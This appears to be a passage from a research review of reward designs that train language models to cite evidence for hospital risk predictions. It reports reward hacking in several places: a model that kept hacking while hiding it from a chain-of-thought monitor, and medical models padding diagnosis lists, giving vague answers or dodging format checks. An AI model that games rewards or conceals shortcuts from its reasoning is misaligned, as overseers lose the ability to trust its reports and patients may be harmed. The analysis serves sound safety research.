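During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the hacking itself didn't decline. Features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would therefore have thought it was improving. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, of which the model didn't mention about 11, there were 126 at the end, of which it didn't mention about 46.

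In a similar run, whatever assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate. That comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it involves only one small run of each kind. Plunkett and colleagues note that researchers widely consider it unsafe to train advanced models directly on their written reasoning, because this could encourage deception.

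Google's penalty reduced the model's reward when it mentioned a shortcut, whereas EAG-RL rewards the model for naming particular features, and no part of its formula depends on whether the model admits to bad behaviour. EAG-RL also scores only the list, so the model can discuss any evidence in its subquestions without losing reward.

But the list has only five places, so rewarding some features discourages the model from naming others. Suppose the model relies on inspired oxygen, which isn't on ConCare's list, and already shares three features with ConCare. If it replaced one of those three with inspired oxygen, its list would more accurately reflect the features it used, but its combined reward would fall by 0.071. As in Google's run, the model can get the highest reward by continuing to use the shortcut without mentioning it.

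Whether this happens in EAG-RL is unknown. One sign would be that the listed features increasingly differ from those discussed in the subquestions. The trained model's response about the 81-year-old discusses her inspired oxygen, heart rate and coma score but lists none of them. That is unremarkable for one patient, since a list of five has to leave something out. It would be more worrying if, across many patients, the lists repeatedly omitted features that the subquestions showed clearly raised or lowered the risk.

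Any such habit could also carry over into later training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses this risk ("CoT" means chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). It warns that if developers use models trained this way to prepare later ones for training, the later models could partly inherit the misleading reasoning. EAG-RL's warm-up is similar on a small scale, because the model learns to imitate those of its own responses that a program selected partly for their overlap with ConCare.

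### Gaming of medical rewards

Models have already found ways to collect medical rewards without reasoning better. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to diagnose difficult pathology cases. The model lists possible diseases in order of likelihood and requests further tests. A larger language model checks whether the correct disease is on the list, and the reward depends on its position:

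reward for position i = exp(−i/τ) / sum of exp(−j/τ) over every position j on the list

The formula should discourage padding the list with extra diseases. When the model has only the initial findings, τ is 0.8, and the reward for a correct disease at the top of a three-item list is 0.73. Adding a fourth disease lowers the reward to 0.72, and a correct disease in fourth place adds only 0.017.

The model still learned to append rare diseases to every case, because a few training cases did involve them. Some of its diagnoses were impossible for the patient's sex. It also gave vague diagnoses, because the checking model tended to accept a broad category as a match for many specific diseases.

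GRPO may help explain why such small rewards were enough. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of responses, so a poor guess can get a large advantage when the others are only slightly worse. For example, if three responses miss the correct disease and a fourth ranks it last, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.017. If the rewards don't differ in any other way, the fourth response gets an advantage of +1.73.

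Hua and colleagues added a penalty of 0.3 for gaming and two checks to trigger it. One flags diagnoses that contradict the facts of the case or basic medical knowledge. The other flags a diagnosis as too vague to be useful if it also matches most of the similar but incorrect diagnoses considered in the original case reports.

Both tricks could work on lists of evidence. Instead of appending rare diseases, a model could add extra features in case one matches, though a strict limit of five entries would prevent this. Instead of giving a vague diagnosis, it could list "blood pressure" when the record has three kinds, or "abnormal labs", which appears in the sample response in EAG-RL's prompt. Exact matching gives no credit for either vague term, but a looser matching program, or a language model acting as judge, might accept them.

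Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, address two other behaviors that earlier researchers had found in models trained on multiple-choice medical questions. Some responses gave only the answer in the section meant for reasoning. For example, when one model was asked how to treat a man's itchy, watery eyes, it wrote only that the best treatment was ketotifen eye drops. Other responses put the reasoning outside that section. This may do little harm if a person can still read the reasoning, but a program that checks only the required section will miss it.

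Tarek and Beheshti's solution subtracts one penalty if the reasoning closely resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and another if too much text comes before the reasoning section. They report better-formatted reasoning and less gaming, with good accuracy. However, both penalties concern the form of a response, so a model could avoid them by writing a paragraph of irrelevant medical facts in the right place.

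EAG-RL's reward doesn't depend on the subquestions, so a model could write a single empty subquestion, list features similar to ConCare's, predict the risk accurately, and receive the same reward as a model that examined the record carefully. The warm-up makes this less likely by teaching the model to write proper subquestions first.

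## Rewards that test more than overlap

A list can match ConCare's even if it misdescribes the patient or has no effect on the predicted risk. Some newer training methods check the evidence against the input, or reward the model for citing evidence that changes the answer. Others train the model's attention weights directly, which EAG-RL's designers chose not to do.

### Evidence that appears in the record

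The closest comparison to EAG-RL is *GLoC-EHR* (Shin and Kim, 2026), which trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to predict whether MIMIC-IV patients would die in hospital, stay more than seven days, or return within 30 days. A separate network turns the recorded events, such as a diagnosis or a low sodium result, into vectors, which the language model reads instead of text. It receives 64 vectors that summarise the whole record and up to 64 more that each represent one event. The model then lists its evidence as bullet points, explains its reasoning and answers yes or no.

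After fine-tuning on about 2,500 rationales from a larger language model that had seen the true outcomes, training continues with GRPO and this reward:

total reward = answer reward + 0.15 × evidence reward + 0.10 × format reward − length penalty

The answer reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. For the evidence reward, a program compares each bullet with the descriptions of the events in the patient's record. The wording has to be close enough and the direction has to agree, so "sodium, high" can't match a low sodium result. No expert list is involved. Each supported finding earns credit for being unusual:

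credit = 1 − share of training records that contain the finding

score = total credit / number of bullets (or 4, if there are fewer than four)

evidence reward = 2 × score − 1

Suppose 10% of training records contain a low pH, 20% fast breathing, 30% a low systolic pressure and 40% a high glucose. These invented lists for the 81-year-old woman would then earn:

| List | Total credit | Divided by | Evidence reward |
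|---|---|---|---|
| Low pH, high glucose, high glucose again, age 81, septic shock | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 5 | −0.40 |
| Low pH, high glucose | 1.5 | 4 | −0.25 |
| Low pH | 0.9 | 4 | −0.55 |
| Low pH, high glucose, low systolic pressure, fast breathing | 3.0 | 4 | +0.50 |

The repeated glucose earns nothing, and neither does septic shock, which isn't in her record. Age also earns nothing, because the program excludes age and sex. Otherwise age would get almost full credit, since there are 126 age groups and any single one is rare. This patient's overlap with ConCare rose after EAG-RL training because age and sex matched, and that match would earn nothing here.

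Shin and Kim adopted these rules after two development runs went wrong. In the first, every supported bullet earned credit, even a repeat. Responses with at least ten duplicates earned an average total of 0.63, while those with no more than two earned 0.15. In the second, the program divided by the number of bullets, with no minimum. The average list shrank from 11 bullets to 5.6, and the number of different supported findings later fell too, from 3.09 to 2.64. Without the minimum of four, the table's list containing only "low pH" would have earned +0.80, the highest score.

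The minimum doesn't remove this incentive completely. Adding to the best list a fifth true finding with a credit of 0.5 would still lower the list's evidence reward from 0.50 to 0.40.

A further term tests whether the bullets are informative. The program deletes the written reasoning, hides the record from the model, and trains the model to give the correct answer from its bullets alone. This resembles the sufficiency test in *ERASER*, but the target is the true outcome instead of the model's own answer. It therefore encourages the model to name evidence that predicts the outcome, whether or not the model relied on that evidence when it first answered.

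Shin and Kim made this term a loss, which acts on the model directly, because as a reward it would have favoured short lists. In about 72% of the training prompts, the patient did not have the outcome, and for these patients longer lists tended to make the correct answer less likely.

The table shows the effect of the two evidence terms, with AUROC and AUPRC averaged over the three tasks:

| Training | AUROC | AUPRC | Bullets with no match in the record | Different supported findings | AUROC from bullets alone |
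|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.658 | 0.201 | 58.2% | 3.92 | 0.690 |
| GRPO without the evidence terms | 0.867 | 0.490 | 57.7% | 3.66 | 0.707 |
| GRPO with the evidence terms | 0.866 | 0.481 | 44.0% | 4.15 | 0.755 |

Ordinary GRPO greatly improved the predictions but left the evidence as unreliable as before. The evidence terms improved the evidence with no clear effect on AUROC. This result is useful for EAG-RL because it shows that evidence and predictions can improve almost independently. A version of the model that answered directly, with no evidence or reasoning, was still slightly more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.873 and an AUPRC of 0.524. Each GRPO version comes from a single training run.

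Some of the 44% of bullets counted as unsupported are probably true. The program matches words, so it rejects "kidney failure" when the record has "renal failure". It can also accept too much, because it counts a bare "sodium" as a match for a low sodium result.

A model that reads the record as text can also find support in it much more easily. Without any special training, Llama-3.3-70B left only 6% of its bullets unsupported, mostly because it repeated lines from its prompt, and its predictions were close to guessing (AUROC 0.549). EAG-RL's models also read text, and every record uses the same 17 feature names, so testing whether "glucose" appears in the record would be nearly worthless. The test would have to cover a value or a direction, such as "glucose, high".

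The other weakness is that unusual findings aren't always relevant. In a patient with heart failure, an old wrist fracture would earn more credit than high blood pressure if fewer records mentioned the fracture. The evidence reward does nothing to prevent this, though the loss for predicting from the bullets discourages it.

Shin and Kim state that their reward measures support in the record, not what caused the answer. They tested causation separately in 2,062 test cases by hiding the event vectors for the findings the model had cited and having it write a new response. As a control, they hid the same number of vectors for uncited findings. The predicted probability moved by 0.013 on average in both conditions, and the answer flipped in 0.9% of cases with cited findings hidden and 1.1% with uncited findings hidden.

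The cited evidence appeared to matter no more than the uncited evidence, but the test removed very little information. The model still named 86% of the hidden findings in its new response, compared with 88% in the control, so it was evidently getting them from the 64 summary vectors. A stronger test would have to remove the findings from both sources.

### Rewarding the right passages and penalising the rest

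Jaccard similarity counts missed evidence and irrelevant evidence together in its denominator. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) score the two separately, using a reward called GEAR. Their models answer questions about long documents in which only a few passages are relevant.

They began with an observation about failures. When models reason about long documents, they copy large parts of them into their reasoning. With documents of 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 55% to 64% of arithmetic problems correctly when less than 40% of its reasoning was copied text. Above that level its accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero. Correct responses also copied more from the passages that mattered and less from the others. The reward aims at that difference:

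GEAR reward = accuracy + 0.1 × overlap with key passages − 0.3 × overlap with distractors

Accuracy is 1 or 0. Each overlap is the share of three-token sequences in the reasoning that also occur in the key passages or in the distractors. If 20% of the sequences occur in key passages and 30% in distractors, the key-passage overlap adds 0.02 to the reward and the distractor overlap subtracts 0.09.

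The key passages are reliable because the data were built around them, a guarantee that ConCare's lists lack. Programs generate some of the training problems and record which facts each answer needs. For ordinary documents, a language model is given one to three short passages and writes a question that they answer. The developers keep the question only if a model can answer it from those passages alone.

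Jaccard similarity doesn't let a developer choose how much a wrong feature lowers the score. If a five-item list shares three features with a five-item expert list, adding a wrong feature lowers the score by 0.05 and adding a right one raises it by 0.14. If the two lists share nothing, adding a wrong feature doesn't change the score. GEAR uses two weights to fix in advance how much right and wrong features change the score.

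In EAG-RL, however, GEAR's formula would just be precision on a different scale. Each entry in a list of five is either on the expert list or off it, so if *p* is the matching share, the two terms come to 0.1*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*), or 0.4*p* − 0.3. Separate weights only matter if there is a third category, such as features that are neither on ConCare's list nor known to be irrelevant. Penalizing only the features known to be irrelevant would then spare near misses such as ConCare's sixth choice.

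The results show that the balance between the two terms matters a great deal. These are the average scores of Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on tests that were not part of its training:

| Training reward | Documents up to 32,000 tokens | Documents up to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 59.2 |
| Accuracy | 78.5 | 70.2 |
| Accuracy and key passages | 73.4 | 61.9 |
| Accuracy and distractor penalty | 72.0 | |
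| All three | 81.3 | 74.8 |

Using only the overlap reward or only the penalty made the model worse than training on accuracy alone. Rewarding overlap with the key passages encouraged the model to copy more of everything. In a 35-billion-parameter model, this reward doubled the length of the reasoning on one retrieval test, from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens, while the full reward cut it to 2,066. The penalty alone discouraged useful copying as well. Setting both weights to 0.1 gave a score of 78.4, no better than accuracy alone. The two larger models also did best with the full reward, though by smaller margins of 1.5 to 2.8 points.

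This is probably the clearest warning for attention-alignment rewards in general. Rewarding agreement with the key passages lowered accuracy, even though the passages were correct, until a penalty controlled the side effects. EAG-RL's limit of five entries partly serves the same purpose, since a model can't pad its list indefinitely.

GEAR measures overlap as a share of the reasoning, so it doesn't measure how many key passages the model covered. A model that copied one key sentence ten times would score as well as one that used ten different key sentences. GLoC-EHR's rules exclude this kind of repetition. GEAR also gives the same reward whether the model used a passage or only copied it.

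### Reasoning that influences the answer

*AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses no expert and instead rewards reasoning for its influence on the answer. After the model has written its reasoning and answer, a program weakens the attention to every word of the reasoning, which normally makes the correct answer less likely. It then adjusts the attention to each word over 200 small steps until the correct answer is likely again. Words whose attention has to recover were presumably important, and the others were filler. The program averages the adjusted attention over all the words and adds the result, as a reward, to an outcome reward of 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

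The paper's description of the average seems to conflict with its formula. In the description, the reward measures how strongly attention has to recover. The printed formula divides each word's final adjustment by its starting value, so a word that stays suppressed gets 1 and a word that recovers fully gets 0. Either the description or the formula presumably has a sign error.

Höth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics and on multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and compared it with the same model trained on outcomes alone:

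| Test | Reasoning, outcome reward only | Reasoning, with influence reward | Solved in four attempts, outcome reward only | Solved in four attempts, with influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 187 tokens | 104 tokens | 90.0% | 89.6% |
| Many subjects (MMLU) | 240 tokens | 130 tokens | 78.5% | 78.6% |

The reasoning shrank to nearly half its length with almost no loss of accuracy. In mathematics, it also contained a larger share of numbers and symbols. But allowing four attempts per question is lenient and could hide a drop in the accuracy of a model's first answers. The shorter reasoning also doesn't settle the question about the formula, because rewarding words that the answer doesn't need might change the length too.

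Höth and colleagues call this kind of influence necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and they have not yet tested whether faithfulness improved. In the hospital case, suppose the model writes "this patient looks stable" and then gives a low risk estimate because of that sentence. The reader still doesn't know which measurements led the model to write it. Much like replacing the list, the method tests the influence of the written words, not the influence of the patient's values.

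Höth and colleagues worry that the reward may also suppress useful habits such as self-correction, because a model that writes "wait, that's wrong" and tries again needs the words of its first attempt only briefly.

Computing time is a practical obstacle. Comparing two lists of names takes almost none, but one pass through EAG-RL's MIMIC-IV training set produces 70,000 responses, and 200 adjustments for each would total 14 million.

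### Evidence that lowers the prediction error

The influence of evidence on an answer is only worth rewarding if it improves the answer. *Cite What You Explore* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this condition into a reward by predicting twice, with and without the evidence.

The BAR system estimates a patient's risk of developing a particular complication, such as a stroke or heart failure, within 30, 90 or 365 days of leaving hospital. Its evidence comes from a knowledge graph, a large database of linked medical facts outside the patient's record. The graph might connect an irregular heartbeat to a clot in the heart, and the clot to a stroke. A language model plans a search through the graph and selects links. A separate neural network then combines those links with the patient's diagnoses to estimate the risk.

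The main part of the reward is the paired gain:

paired gain = prediction error without the evidence − prediction error with the evidence

The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. Suppose the network gives a patient a 20% risk of stroke from the diagnoses alone and 35% with the selected links. If the patient has a stroke, the gain is ln(0.35/0.20), or 0.56. If the patient doesn't, the gain is ln(0.65/0.80), or −0.21. Evidence that raises every patient's predicted risk would therefore lose reward on most patients, while evidence that raises it for those who go on to have a stroke gains reward on average.

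The full reward also subtracts a penalty for searching and adds a bonus for sound citations. To earn the bonus, the system must cite at least one link, without duplicates. Every cited link must exist in the graph, have a recorded source and meet a minimum support score. The system gets a larger search budget for patients whose prediction is uncertain. If the search finds too little, the system uses only the diagnoses and cites nothing, which happened in 16% of cases on MIMIC-III and 20% on MIMIC-IV.

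BAR reached an AUPRC of 19.5 on MIMIC-III and 18.7 on MIMIC-IV, compared with 16.2 and 15.9 for the best competing methods. A language model judge rated 77% and 74% of its citations as relevant to the patient, compared with 59% and 57% for the best alternative tested.

Predictions got substantially worse when the paired gain was removed from the reward. Removing the citation bonus hardly changed predictions, but the share of relevant citations fell substantially. As with GLoC-EHR, the accuracy of the prediction and the evidence a reader sees depended on different parts of the training.

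The paired gain is a clean test of the links because the program can remove them from the prediction, and the language model's plans and explanations affect the risk only through the links it selects. But the gain is measured for the whole set of links, so several useless links can be rewarded along with one useful one. The gain may also overstate the value of the links. Training continues to improve the network's predictions with links, and if its predictions without them get worse, the gain will grow even though the links are no better. Chen, Wang and colleagues also have not tested whether the full chains of reasoning are medically correct.

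EAG-RL couldn't use this reward as it stands. The model's list repeats facts from a record it has already read, so deleting the list might not change the predicted risk even if the model relied on every listed feature. EAG-RL would have to hide those features in the record as well, or make the model predict from the list alone, as GLoC-EHR does.

### Training the attention weights

The remaining methods go back to an expert's highlights but apply them inside the model. Eilertsen and colleagues, whose hate speech classifier appeared earlier, add this loss to the usual one for wrong verdicts:

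attention loss = average over all words of (word's share of attention − human mark)²

Each word's mark is 1 if annotators highlighted it and 0 otherwise. The attention shares add up to 1, so the loss can't reach zero when annotators highlighted several words, but it is lowest when the model spreads its attention evenly over those words.

As the weight on the loss rose from 0 to 100, agreement, measured by the overlap score, rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while the quality of the verdicts changed little. At the chosen weight of 10, the overlap score was more than twice the best earlier method's 0.222. The classifier's macro F1 was 0.682, slightly below the best competitor's 0.699. It was worse than the ordinary classifier at telling hateful posts from harmless ones when both mentioned an identity group, scoring 0.714 against 0.762 on an AUROC-based measure.

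The design may explain why the erasure tests showed no clear gain in faithfulness. The loss applies to only one of the classifier's 144 attention heads, so the other 143 can keep using the same words as before.

Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, trained similar classifiers to bring different kinds of explanation closer to human marks. One version used attention. Another used integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each word as the input changes from blank to the full text. They also measured how far the classifier's confidence fell after they removed the highlighted words:

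| Explanation used in training | F1 | Overlap with human marks | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | | |
| Attention | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.74 |

Attention agreed better with people, but the words highlighted by integrated gradients had more influence on the verdict. The difference was larger in posts that mix Hindi and English, where LIME had the highest overlap, at 0.27, and integrated gradients had the largest fall in confidence, at 0.82. The methods may have highlighted different numbers of words, which would affect both measures. Still, a developer would have chosen a different explanation method by measuring agreement with people than by measuring influence on the verdict.

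The most encouraging evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Attend to Evidence*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such models using boxes around the regions that support each answer. Their method, EASE, adds a loss to reinforcement learning with DAPO. The loss grows as the model's attention moves away from the boxes, and it applies only to responses with correct answers.

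EAG-RL's designers decided against using attention weights because of the many heads and the computation required. EASE also suggests ways around both obstacles. It averages the heads in one layer, two thirds of the way through the model, and considers only how attention is divided among parts of the image. To save memory, it uses at most 64 tokens from each response. A version for patient records could add up the attention to each feature's line and compare the totals with ConCare's weights.

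The choice of layer isn't a detail, though. On three of the tests, ordinary DAPO averaged 79.6:

| Version of EASE | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81.8 |
| Half the boxes slightly displaced | 81.2 |
| Loss also applied to wrong answers | 78.4 |
| Attention from an early layer | 78.6 |
| Attention from the last layer | 78.1 |
| Random boxes | 76.2 |
| Boxes moved off the evidence | 76.3 |

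Supervising attention in the wrong layer, or on incorrect responses, was worse than not supervising it. Across all 11 tests, the full method beat DAPO by 2.5 to 3.1 points in three models.

The rows with random and misplaced boxes are the control that EAG-RL lacks. These boxes made the model worse than no evidence did, so the gain must depend on where the boxes are. For HINT and SCR, by contrast, useless highlights worked as well as human ones.

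Hu and colleagues then tested whether the model used the regions it attended to. On 1,000 new examples, they covered either the evidence or an equally large area elsewhere:

| Model | Full image | Evidence covered | Other area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 79.0% | 19.6% | 73.4% |
| EASE | 82.3% | 10.9% | 76.1% |

Both models depended heavily on the evidence, EASE more so. In a second test, the researchers left the image intact but blocked attention to the evidence in the supervised layer. EASE's accuracy fell to 74.4%, compared with 80.5% when they blocked the same amount of attention elsewhere. Covering the evidence had a much larger effect, so most of the information must reach the answer by other routes. Attention in this layer seems to be a useful training target, but it is far from a full account of how the model uses the image.

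EASE may have succeeded partly because the evidence for its questions is easy to mark. For a question about the colour of a car, a single box around the car is enough. The evidence that a patient will die is usually spread over several measurements, none of them decisive, so an expert's highlights would be harder to get right.

### Three questions for each design

The designs differ in which properties of the evidence they train for:

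| Method | Does the evidence match the expert? | Is it in the input? | Does it affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAG-RL | Rewarded | Not checked beyond the feature's name | Not rewarded or tested |
| GLoC-EHR | No expert in the reward | Rewarded | Must predict the outcome by itself; hiding it barely changed the answer |
| GEAR | Rewarded, with a penalty for distractors | Yes, since the reward counts copied text | Not rewarded or tested |
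| AtManRL | No expert | Not checked | Rewarded, for the written reasoning |
| BAR | No expert | Checked against a knowledge graph instead of the record | Rewarded if it improves the prediction |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | Trained through attention | Yes, by design | Not trained; tests showed no clear gain |
| EASE | Trained through attention | Yes, by design | Not trained directly; tests showed a gain |

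The last two questions don't make the expert unnecessary, because evidence can be in the record and affect the answer but still be a shortcut. Suppose a model at one hospital bases its risk estimate on the number of overnight blood tests and cites that number. The number is in the record, determines the answer, and improves the prediction at that hospital, so GLoC-EHR, AtManRL and BAR's paired gain could all reward it. Only the comparison with an expert could penalize it, and only if the expert doesn't use the same shortcut. ConCare might use it, because it learned from the same kind of outcomes, so a clinician's list would be a better safeguard.

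EAG-RL could combine the questions by giving credit for a shared feature only if changing its value also changes the predicted risk. In the earlier invented example of two models with identical lists, if the minimum change were 0.05, the model that used its list would get credit for pH, age and glucose, and the model that only named features would get none. This check would require at least three more responses for each one scored in training, and probably several times that, because a single pair of responses can differ by chance.
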